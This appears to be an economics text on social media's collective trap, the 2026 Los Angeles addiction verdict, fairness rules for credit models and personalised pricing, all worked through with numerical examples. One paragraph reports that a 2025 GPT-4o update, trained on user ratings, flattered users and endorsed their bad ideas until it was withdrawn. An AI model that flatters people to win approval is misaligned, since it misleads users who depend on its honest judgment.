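Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, including Jiménez-Durán, measured an externality that is easy to mistake for enthusiasm for social media. They asked American college students how much money they would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The average student wanted $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram while other students stayed. If people's choices are taken to show their preferences, as is usual, these amounts imply that both platforms made their users better off.

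The researchers then asked about the case where the other students at the university left too. Now the average user would pay $28 for everyone, including themselves, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Among active users, 64% on TikTok and 48% on Instagram would have been better off if nobody around them used the platform.

The two answers are consistent. For the student, staying on TikTok with everyone else is worth $59 more than leaving alone, and $28 less than having everyone leave for a month. Being off TikTok while others use it is therefore $87 worse than being off it when nobody does. Most of what the student appears to gain from the app is relief from being left out, a harm that the app's popularity created. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap.

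This trap resembles the jam on Pigou's narrow road, where every driver chooses sensibly but all would gain from a different arrangement. People can be caught in it without being weak-willed or mistaken. The evidence comes from students' answers to questions about a single month, and older people with fewer friends on one app may feel less pressure. Still, it shows that even a thoughtful decision to use a platform can be a poor measure of what the platform adds to people's lives.

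The remedies differ as well. Someone who scrolls for too long can benefit from a time limit, an enforced break or a feed without autoplay. These don't help a student who would leave only if everybody else did, because that student needs a rule for the whole group. In December 2025, Australia began requiring large platforms to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Such a rule also takes the platform away from children who were using it happily.

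### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube, which Google owns, negligent in designing their platforms. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. The jury found that the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in the harm. According to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), the jury awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial.

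Section 230, an American law passed in 1996, shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on design features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, which gives users no natural place to stop. In the two-selves model, these features make it easier for the impulsive self to keep going.

Throughout the trial, the companies objected to evidence about content. The objection has some force under the model, because Kleinberg and colleagues argue that one cannot judge a feature like autoplay apart from the posts it delivers. Autoplay is harmless if those posts are good for the user. But the companies also choose which posts to deliver, and courts have yet to settle how far Section 230 protects the ranking itself.

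Meta's broader defence is that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". It is hard to establish what caused one person's illness. The studies by Gauthier and by Stray, which found no effect on well-being, do little to support this defence, because they changed how adults' feeds were ranked and did not test what years of use do to a child. YouTube argued that it is not a social media platform, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

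In June, the trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July. The $6 million award is about 20 minutes of Meta's 2024 revenue, too little to change how the company ranks posts. The threat comes from the thousands of similar lawsuits that the case may influence, since a thousand such awards would cost $6 billion. One day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury had imposed a $375 million penalty on Meta in a case the state brought over children's mental health and safety. Meta said it would appeal that penalty too.

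### Chatbots trained on approval

Chatbot developers can make the same mistake with user ratings that social networks make with replies. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. Users in a small trial had seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI released it even though some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A thumbs-up takes more thought than a click, but people also approve of being told they are right, just as Twitter users who rated tweets preferred a feed with fewer opponents in it.

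## Loan decisions and the cost of fairness rules

A lender's program estimates the chance that an applicant will repay, often as a credit score, and approves everyone above a cut-off. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender $1,000 and a default costs it $4,000. If the chance of repayment is *p*, the expected profit in dollars is 1,000*p* − 4,000(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 4,000/5,000, or 0.80. In general, the break-even chance is the loss divided by the sum of the gain and the loss.

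Borrowers also gain or lose from loans. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 30 to the borrower, perhaps because it buys a car that leads to a better job, and a default costs the borrower 40. For borrower and lender combined, a repaid loan creates 40 and a default destroys 80. Lending therefore raises total surplus when the repayment probability *p* is above 80/120, or about 0.67.

The lender turns away everyone whose chance of repaying is between 0.67 and 0.80, although lending to them would do more good than harm. At 0.75, for example, the lender would lose 2.5 on average and the borrower would gain 12.5. If a higher interest rate added 4 to the repayment, both would expect to gain. Lenders do charge riskier borrowers more, but many places cap interest rates. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss also showed in 1981 that a higher rate can drive away the safest borrowers and tempt the others to take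 bigger risks, so a lender may do better to refuse people than to raise its rate.

In South Africa, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman persuaded a lender that charged about 200% annual interest to reconsider a random selection of applicants it had narrowly rejected. Within a year, these applicants were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry than those the lender had not reconsidered. The loans also made money, so the lender's cut-off had been too strict even for maximising profit.

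### When default costs the lender little

Suppose a lender collects fees early in the loan, so that a default costs it only 2. Its cut-off falls to 2/12, or 0.17. If a borrower who defaults still loses 40, including the fees, the cut-off that maximises total surplus falls only to 42/82, or 0.51. If the borrower loses the fees on top of the 40, that cut-off stays at 0.67, because the fees only move money from the borrower to the lender.

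In the milder case, an applicant with a 0.40 chance of repaying brings this lender an expected profit of 2.8 but can expect to lose 12. Borrowing is worthwhile only if the chance of repaying is above 40/70, or about 0.57, so an applicant who knew the odds would not apply. One who overestimated their chance at 0.70 would expect to gain 9 and would take the loan. The lender profits from this mistake, which is an internality, and a program that maximises the lender's profit will approve such applicants.

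The evidence on whether borrowers make this mistake is mixed. Paige Marta Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman compared people just above and just below a payday lender's approval cut-off in Texas, and found that getting a loan made bankruptcy more likely. But Hunt Allcott and colleagues found in 2022 that payday borrowers in Indiana predicted their own behaviour quite well. On average they put their chance of borrowing again soon at 70%, and the true figure was 74%. The error was much larger among people who had taken few payday loans, which suggests that new customers need the most protection.

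### Three definitions of fairness

The first lender, which loses 40 on each default, illustrates how fairness rules work. Suppose it has 2,000 applicants from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one, and can sort them accurately into three levels of risk.

| Chance of repaying | Per 100 in the larger group | Per 100 in the smaller group | Lender's expected profit per loan | Borrower's expected gain per loan |
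|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 20 | 5 | 23 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 20 | −5 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 60 | −30 | −26 |

The lender makes money only on applicants with a chance of 0.9, so it approves 60% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one. It applies the same cut-off to everybody. Whether the result is fair depends on the definition:

- Equal approval rates, also called demographic parity. The same share of each group gets a loan. The lender fails this test, by 60% to 20%.
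- Equal opportunity. Among people who would repay, the same share of each group gets a loan. Per 100 applicants, the larger group has 72 such people and the lender approves 54 of them, or 75%. The smaller group has 44 and the lender approves 18, or 41%. It fails again.
- Predictive parity. Among people who get a loan, the same share of each group repays. The figure is 90% in both groups, so the lender passes.

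Simple arithmetic connects the three. In any group,

approval rate = (share of good borrowers approved × share of the group who would repay) / share of loans repaid

If the lender approves the same share of good borrowers in both groups, and the same share of each group's loans is repaid, the approval rates must be in the ratio 72 to 44. All three definitions can hold together only if the two groups would repay at the same rate. In 2016 Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and independently Alexandra Chouldechova, proved related results for risk scores. When groups repay at different rates and forecasts are imperfect, a lender cannot have both scores that are equally reliable for both groups and equal error rates.

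### Rules that hurt the group they protect

A lender that must follow one of these rules will choose the most profitable way to do so. In the example, the larger group has 20 times as many applicants, so the lender keeps lending to it as before and lends more to the smaller group. The table shows the results for the smaller group's 100 applicants.

| Rule | Loans | Loans repaid | Borrowers' total gain | Lender's profit from this group |
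|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit alone | 20 | 18 | 460 | 100 |
| Equal opportunity | 45 | 33 | 510 | −150 |
| Equal approval rates | 60 | 36 | 120 | −600 |
| Best for the borrowers | 40 | 32 | 640 | 0 |

An equal opportunity rule helps the smaller group a little. A rule requiring equal approval rates triples the group's loans but removes about three quarters of its gains, because 20 of the loans go to people who will probably default.

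*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows when this happens. It measures borrowers' outcomes by the average change in a group's credit scores, which rise with repayment and fall with default. Both fairness rules can raise, lower or leave unchanged the protected group's average score, and neither is always better. Equal approval rates do the most damage when the protected group is small, because the lender would rather make bad loans to a few people than give up good loans to many. If the smaller group in the example had 500 applicants instead of 100, the lender would approve 40% of each group. The smaller group would then get its best possible result, and the larger group would lose a third of its loans.

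Equal opportunity can also make a lender stricter. Suppose a poor group contains a few very safe borrowers and many very risky ones. A profit-maximising lender may already approve nearly all of the group's good borrowers, a larger share than in the richer group, so the rule gives the lender a reason to lend less to the poor group.

Liu and colleagues also proved that a lender that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score if every loan it finds worth making also benefits the borrower on average. The ordinary lender meets this condition because its cut-off of 0.80 is above the borrower's cut-off of 0.57. The lender with the fees does not, and requiring it to approve both groups equally would only spread the harmful loans more evenly between them.

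They suggest a more direct rule, under which the lender does as much good as possible for the disadvantaged group within a fixed limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender could choose the option in the last row of the table by giving up a profit of 100. The lender would have to predict how a loan affects a borrower, which is harder than predicting repayment. Fairness rules look better if the lender underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, because it then refuses many people who would have repaid.

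The analysis so far covers a single round of loans, but people who repay may be safer customers next time. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) simulated this effect in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, with 500,000 applicants based on American credit scores. A repaid loan earned the lender 1 and a default cost it 5. Repaying added 75 points to a borrower's score, and defaulting took away 150. A cut-off of about 655 for Black applicants maximised the lender's initial profit. Lowering it to about 580, with no change for white applicants, gave the lender a better result in the next round and also benefited Black applicants.

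The comparison leaves out what the lender lost on the extra loans in the first round, so it does not show that lowering the cut-off recovers those losses. The benefit also depended on how the lender pursued fairness. When it tried to close the gap between the groups, it refused more white applicants instead of raising approvals in the worse-off group, and its own result was best when it gave fairness no weight.

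The simulation also showed a danger in rewarding accuracy. Valdrighi and colleagues tested a lender that minimised wrong decisions when scores could only fall. Its accuracy improved as more Black borrowers defaulted, because people whose scores have fallen very low are easy to reject correctly.

### What happens in real credit markets

More accurate predictions of default do not help all borrowers equally. Andreas Fuster and colleagues compared a traditional statistical model with a machine-learning model on millions of American mortgages. The machine-learning model predicted default more accurately, but Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to see their estimated risk fall. In a simulated market, it slightly increased the number of people who could get a loan and slightly narrowed the gap in approvals between groups, but widened the gap in interest rates. Most of the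 change came from the model's greater flexibility rather than from inferring borrowers' race, so hiding race more thoroughly would not have prevented it.

Forecasts are also less reliable for some groups than for others. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found that credit scores are noisier for minority and low-income applicants, who often have short credit histories. They estimated that making the scores equally precise would remove about half of the gap in approvals. Doing so would not make lending less fair, but the extra data would cost money.

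Robert Bartlett and colleagues looked for differences in mortgage rates that risk could not explain. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies, take over the risk of default on many American mortgages for a fee that depends on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. If two borrowers have the same fee, a lender has little reason to charge them different rates unless one will accept a higher rate. Black and Latino borrowers paid higher rates than others with the same risk, both on these loans and on government-insured ones, which cost them more than $450 million a year. Online lenders, which rely heavily on algorithms, had similar gaps on Fannie and Freddie loans and smaller gaps on government-insured loans.

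In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the attorney general of Massachusetts, so no court tested them. The state alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that this put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Judging an applicant by that rate treats an average as if it described the individual, as UnitedHealth's forecasts of nursing-home stays did.

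### Whose interests the definitions serve

In *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, Kasy (2024) objects that most definitions of fairness count a decision as biased only if it departs from profit maximisation. In his example, a company's program passes over two Black employees for promotion because it predicts that they will have to care for children or elderly relatives. An economist could testify that the program is unbiased because the prediction helps the company maximise profit.

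In the lending example, a lender with a perfect forecast would approve exactly the people who would repay, 72 in every 100 of the larger group and 44 in every 100 of the smaller. Every good borrower would get a loan and every loan would be repaid, so equal opportunity and predictive parity would both hold, and only equal approval rates would fail. Kasy proves more generally that violations of most of the fairness definitions shrink as decisions approach the most profitable ones possible under perfect information. Under these definitions, whatever made one group less able to repay, including past discrimination, counts as a legitimate reason to refuse loans to its members.

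But no lender has such a forecast. With the forecast in the example, the profit-maximising lender misses equal opportunity by 34 percentage points, so it would still have to change its decisions to meet the definition. Lenders' records also understate how far they are from the ideal, because lenders only learn whether applicants repay if they lend to them.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, add that the usual definitions leave out inequality within groups and don't count it in a decision's favour when it offsets an injustice elsewhere. They would judge a program by its effect on people's lives, using a social welfare function or a measure of inequality. They also ask who gets to choose the objective, and propose inferring from decisions how much a decision-maker values each person's gains. For example, when the lender refuses someone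 with a repayment chance of 0.7, it avoids an expected loss of 5 and denies the borrower an expected gain of 9, so it must value a dollar of the borrower's gain at less than 56 cents of its own.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, also start from a social welfare function but separate the forecast from the decision. Suppose a planner with a limited number of loans gives 1.25 times as much weight to repayments by a disadvantaged group. An applicant from that group with a 0.72 chance of repaying then ranks equally with an applicant from outside it with a 0.90 chance. This changes the cut-offs but gives the planner no reason to make the forecast less accurate. The forecast should use all informative data, including group membership and records shaped by past discrimination, as long as the planner corrects for any known bias in those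 records.

Private firms may not share the planner's aims, and some may want to discriminate. When people make the decisions, each extra fact a regulator lets firms consider improves their forecasts but also gives prejudiced firms another way to screen people out. Using software can remove this trade-off if firms must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule. In the model of Rambachan and colleagues, a regulator with this information can force prejudiced and unprejudiced firms to make the same choices, which eliminates discrimination.

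That result depends on the assumption that firms and society care about the same outcome, which is often false in lending. An auditor who examined the lender that charges fees would find a cut-off of 0.17, applied to everyone without prejudice. Disclosure would make the harm visible, but another rule would be needed to stop it.

Fu, Aseri and colleagues argue in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms* that fairness rules can also discourage firms from investing in accuracy, because accuracy costs money and a firm will pay for it only if it can use the results. In their model, forecasts are less accurate for the protected group. Equal opportunity then makes the firm accept more applicants from the group it finds harder to judge, or fewer from the group it judges well, so greater accuracy adds less to its profit. The firm invests less in accuracy and protects itself by becoming stricter with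 everyone. When lending is risky enough, both groups get fewer loans than they would under a single cut-off, and the firm also earns less.

Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, who proposed equal opportunity in 2016, argued instead that the rule gives the firm a reason to improve its forecasts about the protected group, because the firm bears the cost of poor ones. Much depends on which investments are available to the firm. Fu and colleagues assume that any investment improves forecasts more for the regular group, but a lender that could collect records of rent and utility payments for people with short credit histories might respond as Hardt and his colleagues hoped. Neither team has tested its prediction on real lenders.

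### How much profit a fairer rule costs

A lender or regulator with several aims can also trade them off openly. Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study programs that approve a person when

(1 − α) × expected profit + α × expected gain in welfare ≥ 0

where α runs from 0, for profit alone, to 1, for welfare alone. (It is a different α from the one in the social welfare functions earlier.) In the lending example, the program starts approving people with a chance of 0.7 once α reaches about 0.36. It never approves those at 0.2, since both sides expect to lose.

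A rule of equal approval rates requires some loans that are expected to leave both the lender and the borrower worse off. Rolf and colleagues show that imposing this rule is equivalent to giving every approval in the disadvantaged group a positive social value and every approval in the advantaged group a negative one. To justify a loan with a 0.2 chance of repayment, the positive value must outweigh the lender's expected loss of 30, even though the borrower also has an expected loss of 26.

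The first gains in welfare tend to require giving up the least profit. In a test on 39,817 YouTube videos, Rolf and colleagues estimated that giving up 0.1% of engagement would raise average quality, measured by how unlikely a video was to promote a conspiracy theory, by 1.1%. Once much more engagement had been given up, raising quality another 0.3% would mean losing 5.2% of engagement. The method's results depend on how accurate its welfare forecasts are. In a test on fishing for abalone, with forecasts learned from just 16 animals, giving any weight to sustainability made the catch less sustainable.

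The trade-off between accuracy and equality depends on the data available to the program. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe all the combinations of the two that a given set of data allows, and ask when a regulator should ban an input. If the program may use group membership, banning any other useful input leaves the regulator worse off, whatever balance of accuracy and equality they prefer. Banning group membership itself is also a mistake for every such regulator if the best program for each group serves that group better than the other. If the data describe one group poorly even at best, as credit scores may do for people with short credit histories, some regulators could reasonably want that ban. They might even accept larger errors for both groups to narrow the gap between the groups' errors.

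Other theorists doubt that statistical fairness and social welfare can be measured on the same scale. Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, imagine a doctor who knows only which of two equal-sized groups each patient belongs to. Suppose treatment would help 80% of one group and 20% of the other, and would harm everyone else. Someone choosing from behind a veil of ignorance would treat all of the first group and none of the second, which is the right decision for 80% of the patients in each. A rule requiring equal error rates would force the doctor to treat the same share of each group, and only half of all decisions would be right. If one group did better than 50% under that rule, the other would do worse, so the rule looks worse the more a person fears ending up in the unlucky group. The same conflict can arise with loans, because some applicants are better off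 without one.

Regulators could also tax unfairness and let lenders decide how to respond. In *Balancing Profit and Fairness in Risk-Based Pricing Markets*, Thibodeau, Nekoei and colleagues (2025) simulated markets for credit and health insurance. Firms paid more tax the more unevenly customers from different income groups took up their products. A program that learned the tax rates by trial and error made take-up fairer by as much as 16%. But the study defined welfare as average after-tax profit multiplied by fairness, so it left out what borrowers gained or lost.

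### What the law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, religion and several other traits. A lender therefore cannot normally set a different cut-off for each racial group, although equal approval rates or equal opportunity would usually require this. Outside mortgages, it generally may not ask for an applicant's race, which makes unequal results hard to detect. It must also give rejected applicants the specific reasons, however complicated its model.

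For decades, federal regulators also applied the act to disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice hits one group harder without a good business reason. The government has been abandoning this approach. In April 2025, the president ordered agencies to give such cases low priority. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules under the act and to tightly limit special loan programmes for underserved groups, which are the main exception to the ban on using race or sex. States can still enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest.

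European law gives applicants more rights over the program. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision, subject to strict limits in data-protection law, if lenders rely heavily on the score. In February 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the program used their data, and that a mathematical formula is not enough.

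The EU's AI Act classes programs that judge people's creditworthiness as high-risk. It requires detailed records, human oversight and checks for bias. It also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. The requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027.

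The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, deals with harmful loans more directly. Lenders must assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest, may not use data from social networks, and may lend only if the borrower is likely to meet the terms. Applicants assessed by a program can ask for a person to review the decision. A cut-off of 0.17 would be hard to defend under the directive, but the directive does not help an applicant with a 0.75 chance of repaying whom the ordinary lender turns away.

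## Prices set for each buyer

Cinemas have long charged students and pensioners less than other customers for the same seat. Economists call it price discrimination when a seller charges people different prices for the same thing even though it costs the same to serve them. A higher interest rate for a riskier borrower is not price discrimination, because it covers a higher expected cost. Sellers can now use software to estimate the most each customer would pay, based on that customer's data, and set individual prices accordingly. Companies call this personalised pricing, and critics call it surveillance pricing.

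Suppose a good costs 2 per unit to make, and three buyers value it at 10, 7 and 3. A seller that must charge everyone the same price will charge 7, which brings a profit of 10, compared with 8 at a price of 10 and 3 at a price of 3. The first buyer keeps a surplus of 3, the second breaks even, and the third goes without the good despite valuing it at more than it costs to make.

A seller that knows what each buyer would pay charges the three buyers 10, 7 and 3. All three now buy, and the total surplus rises from 13 to 14, which is the most possible, so the outcome is efficient. But the seller takes the whole surplus, so none of the buyers, including the third, who now has the good, is better off than without it.

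Most sellers know less than this, and the result depends on what they know.

| What the seller can tell | Prices charged | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 to everyone | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| Everyone's value | 10, 7 and 3 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Only who values it most | 10 to that buyer, 7 to the others | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Only who values it least | 3 to that buyer, 7 to the others | 11 | 3 | 14 |

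When a seller uses data to identify the buyer willing to pay the most, the only effect is to move 3 from that buyer to the seller, whereas identifying the buyer willing to pay the least creates an extra sale and leaves nobody worse off.

Setting a different price for each buyer requires market power, because a rival with the same costs would undercut the seller unless the two coordinated. Buyers must also be unable to resell, or the third buyer could buy at 3 and sell to the first at 9.

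### From data to a price

People rarely say the most they would pay, so a seller has to infer it. One way is to quote prices at random and record who buys. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, did this with ZipRecruiter, an American website where employers pay a monthly fee to advertise jobs. In September 2015, the site quoted each of nearly 8,000 new business customers one of ten monthly prices. Of those quoted $19, 36% subscribed, compared with 11% of those quoted $399.

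Each customer had already told the site about itself, including its location, the type of job and the benefits on offer. From these answers, a statistical model estimated how quickly each kind of customer's chance of subscribing fell as the price rose. Since an extra subscriber costs the site almost nothing, the best price for a customer with features *x* is the price *p* that maximises

*p* × (chance that a customer with features *x* subscribes at price *p*)

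Suppose a small firm has a 30% chance of subscribing at $150 and a 10% chance at $300. The expected revenue is $45 at the lower price and $30 at the higher one, so the program quotes $150. If a larger firm's chances are 35% and 25%, expected revenue is $52.50 and $75, so the program quotes $300.

Shops can also use other kinds of data. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer-protection agency, ordered eight companies to explain the pricing and customer-profiling tools they sell. Its staff published early findings based on documents from six of them (FTC, 2025). The tools could use a shopper's location, past purchases, mouse movements, and whether the shopper sorted products by price, from lowest to highest.

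A seller can get some buyers to pay more without showing them a different price tag. In the staff's hypothetical examples, a pharmacy leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they would buy anyway, and a shop shows a new parent expensive baby thermometers first. Each thermometer costs the same for everyone, but the new parent is likely to pay more.

The companies had at least 250 clients between them, including grocers, clothes shops and online casinos. Several of the companies claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%. The findings do not show how many clients set individual prices, and some of the companies denied that their tools did so. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson objected that the agency had rushed out findings from a couple of months of documents.

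### What individual prices did at ZipRecruiter

ZipRecruiter had been charging everyone $99. Dubé and Misra used their model to estimate what the company would earn, and what its customers would gain, at other prices. The figures are averages per potential customer, including those who don't subscribe.

| Pricing | Monthly price | Revenue | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single price | $327 | $39.01 | $95.22 |
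| Individual prices | $126 to $6,292 | $46.57 | $71.41 |
| Individual prices, capped | $126 to $499 | $42.21 | $93.28 |

Individual prices raised profit by 19% over the best single price and cut total consumer surplus by 25%. Customers lost more than the site gained, so profit and consumer surplus combined fell, unlike in the three-buyer example. Because the program's estimates were far from perfect, it earned only 30% of what it would have earned by knowing exactly what each customer would pay. Some customers who valued the service highly would therefore have received quotes above their limit and left.

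Still, 63% of customers were quoted less than $327. The other 37% lost out, and they were more often larger companies hiring full-time staff with good benefits.

A second experiment tested the predictions on about 5,300 new customers. ZipRecruiter randomly assigned each customer to a price of $99, a price of $249 or an individual price of up to $499, and earned $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 per potential customer, respectively. Individual prices earned 10% more than the $249 price, which was close to the prediction, but the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. ZipRecruiter then raised its price for everyone to $249.

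### Do poorer buyers pay less?

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, argues that personalised pricing mostly means discounts for customers who would otherwise leave. These customers are often poorer, so the savings matter more to them. The ZipRecruiter results give this some support, because smaller firms tended to receive the lower quotes.

Dubé and Misra also judged the prices with the family of social welfare functions described earlier, in which a higher α gives more weight to those who have least. With no weight on equality, individual prices left customers as a group 25% worse off than the single price did. Customers were better off under individual prices once α passed about 0.94, and 39% better off at an α of 2.

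Microeconomic Insights' *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?* reports that individual prices for ride-hailing would reduce riders' total surplus by 2–3% compared with uniform prices set by the platform, but leave 62.5% of riders better off. Riders willing to pay more for a shorter wait would be worse off.

Whether individual prices leave customers better off depends on the price they are compared with. Every individual price the model recommended for ZipRecruiter was higher than the $99 customers had been paying. Compared with the $249 the site later charged, even the capped individual prices reduced total consumer surplus by 11%, and they looked better only if equality was given heavy weight. A seller that tests random prices to train a program to charge buyers different amounts can also use the results to learn how far it can raise the price for everyone.

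Willingness to pay a high price also does not always indicate wealth. A household may accept a high price because it has no car, no nearby alternative or no time to compare, and ZipRecruiter's customers were businesses, not households. *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, by Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei, cites an investigation which found that a test-preparation company charged Asian Americans more, even after allowing for income. Black and Latino borrowers also paid more than others for mortgages with the same risk. The defence is plausible where people are sensitive to price mainly because their budgets are tight, and weak where it is mainly because they can shop around.

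Restricting the seller's data would not reliably help customers. Dubé and Misra tried 62 combinations of customer information, and all of them left customers with less total surplus than the best single price. Customers lost almost $1 more each when the seller used only the data on job benefits than when it also used the type of company and the number of vacancies. Capping the price worked better, as the $499 cap reduced customers' loss from 25% to 2% and still left profit 8% above that of the best single price. In the three-buyer example, a cap of 7 has the same result as the table's last row, with all three buyers served and nobody worse off than under a single price.

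### When the buyer is mistaken

In the example, the good was worth 10, 7 and 3 to its buyers. Suppose another buyer believes it is worth 9 but will find it worth only 5. At a single price of 7, this buyer loses 2. A seller that sets individual prices charges 9, and the buyer loses 4.

With a unit cost of 2, the seller earns 7 and the buyer loses 4, so the sale still creates a surplus of 3. If the cost were 6, the seller would earn only 3, and the sale would produce a net loss of 1 even though both sides agreed to it.

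The legal scholar Oren Bar-Gill distinguishes personalised prices based on people's preferences from those based on mistakes that inflate demand. He argues that basing prices on preferences hurts consumers but improves efficiency, while basing them on mistakes hurts consumers more and may also reduce efficiency. A later paper by Bar-Gill, Cass Sunstein and Inbal Talgam-Cohen, described in Harvard Magazine's *Controlling AI Influence Over Consumers* (2024), argues that pricing based on mistakes can be exploitative and sometimes illegal. The buyer pays more because of a stronger bias, not because they have more money or like the product more.

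Individual prices can also help people who underestimate a good's value. Someone who believes a good is worth 3 when it is worth 8 would not buy it at a uniform price of 7, but would gain 5 by buying it at a personal price of 3. However, the seller has a strong incentive to correct underestimates through advertising, and none to correct overestimates.

As with loans, a program can profit from buyers' mistakes without detecting them, but it can also use inexperience as a signal. In one of the FTC's hypothetical cases, a car dealership's touchscreen classes a visitor as a first-time buyer, who may know less about the options, and the dealership promotes particular loans and maintenance products to them. Bar-Gill suggests that regulators use personalised law, which would give different people different protection. Regulators would then need to identify which buyers are mistaken, which is harder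 than observing who buys.

### How equal should prices be?

A rule could limit the gap between the prices two groups pay. Cohen and colleagues found that a loose limit can raise total surplus and a tight one can reduce it.

For example, suppose a good costs the seller 2, and two groups have 100 potential buyers each. The most that each buyer would pay is spread evenly from 0 to 10 in the first group and from 0 to 30 in the second. Without a limit, the most profitable prices are 6 for the first group and 16 for the second. The table shows the results of Cohen and colleagues' formulas as the limit gets stricter.

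| Largest gap allowed | Prices | Profit | First group's surplus | Second group's surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 6 and 16 | 813 | 80 | 327 | 1,220 |
| 6 | 7 and 13 | 773 | 45 | 482 | 1,300 |
| 2 | 8 and 10 | 653 | 20 | 667 | 1,340 |
| 0 | 16 and 16 | 653 | 0 | 327 | 980 |

With a limit of 6, ten people in the first group who value the good at between 6 and 7 stop buying, and ten in the second who value it at between 13 and 16 start, so the total rises. At a limit of 2, the seller would earn just as much by charging everyone 16 and losing the first group's business. Under any tighter limit, the seller earns more that way, so the first group gets nothing and the second pays as much as it did without a rule.

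The limit that produces the highest total surplus also cuts the first group's surplus by three quarters. If that group's values are low because its members are poor, the rule makes poor people pay more so that others can pay less. A regulator would also need good estimates of demand to find the seller's breaking point.

Besides equal prices, Cohen and colleagues consider three definitions of fairness: equal shares of each group buying, equal average surplus, and equal average value among the people who don't buy. When the groups' average values differ, no prices satisfy all four definitions, much as lenders cannot satisfy all the usual definitions of fairness at once. In the researchers' main model, where values are spread evenly as in the table, moving towards equal shares or equal surplus always lowers the total, while moving towards equal values among non-buyers always raises it.

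A seller can apply a fairness rule when it estimates demand or later, when it sets prices. In *Learning Fair Demand Models*, Elmachtoub, Kim and Tan (2026) compare the two approaches and warn against a standard machine-learning method, making the demand forecast equally accurate for two groups of buyers. To do this, the program has to worsen its forecast for the group it predicts better. It can overstate that group's sensitivity to price, which lowers the group's price, or understate it, which raises the price. Either error satisfies the rule, so the rule can help or hurt buyers depending on which error the program makes.

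Rules about prices or sales have more predictable effects, but the better stage for applying them varies. When the groups are about the same size and have paid similar prices in the past, buyers do better if the seller narrows price gaps at the estimation stage, or uses the pricing stage to narrow gaps in the share of each group that buys. In a test using data on a vaccine against tick-borne encephalitis, with buyers grouped by income, applying the rule on shares at the pricing stage was better for profit, buyers and total surplus than applying it at the estimation stage. For the other rules, neither stage was better on every measure.

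### Disclosure or a ban

In December 2025, Consumer Reports and two partner organisations published a test of Instacart, the American grocery delivery service. About 400 volunteers checked the prices of the same products from the same shops at the same time. Around three quarters of the products had more than one price, and some people's prices were up to 23% higher than others'. Instacart said it had varied prices at random, without using personal data, and it ended its price tests that month. Random prices are not personalised, but ZipRecruiter needed data from this kind of test before it could personalise its prices.

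A New York State law that took effect in November 2025 requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. The National Retail Federation sued, arguing that the notice violated free speech, but a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

The FTC proposed a similar approach nationwide in August 2026. Ferguson, by then its chairman, said in the announcement that the agency had no power to ban personalised pricing in all circumstances. Under the draft policy, a company would probably break existing law if it personalised a price that customers reasonably expected to be the same for everyone and did not clearly tell them. It would also have to explain the basis for the price and the types of data used. The draft allows for some variation that people already expect. FTC staff gave the example of ride fares that differ between neighbourhoods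 with different supply and demand.

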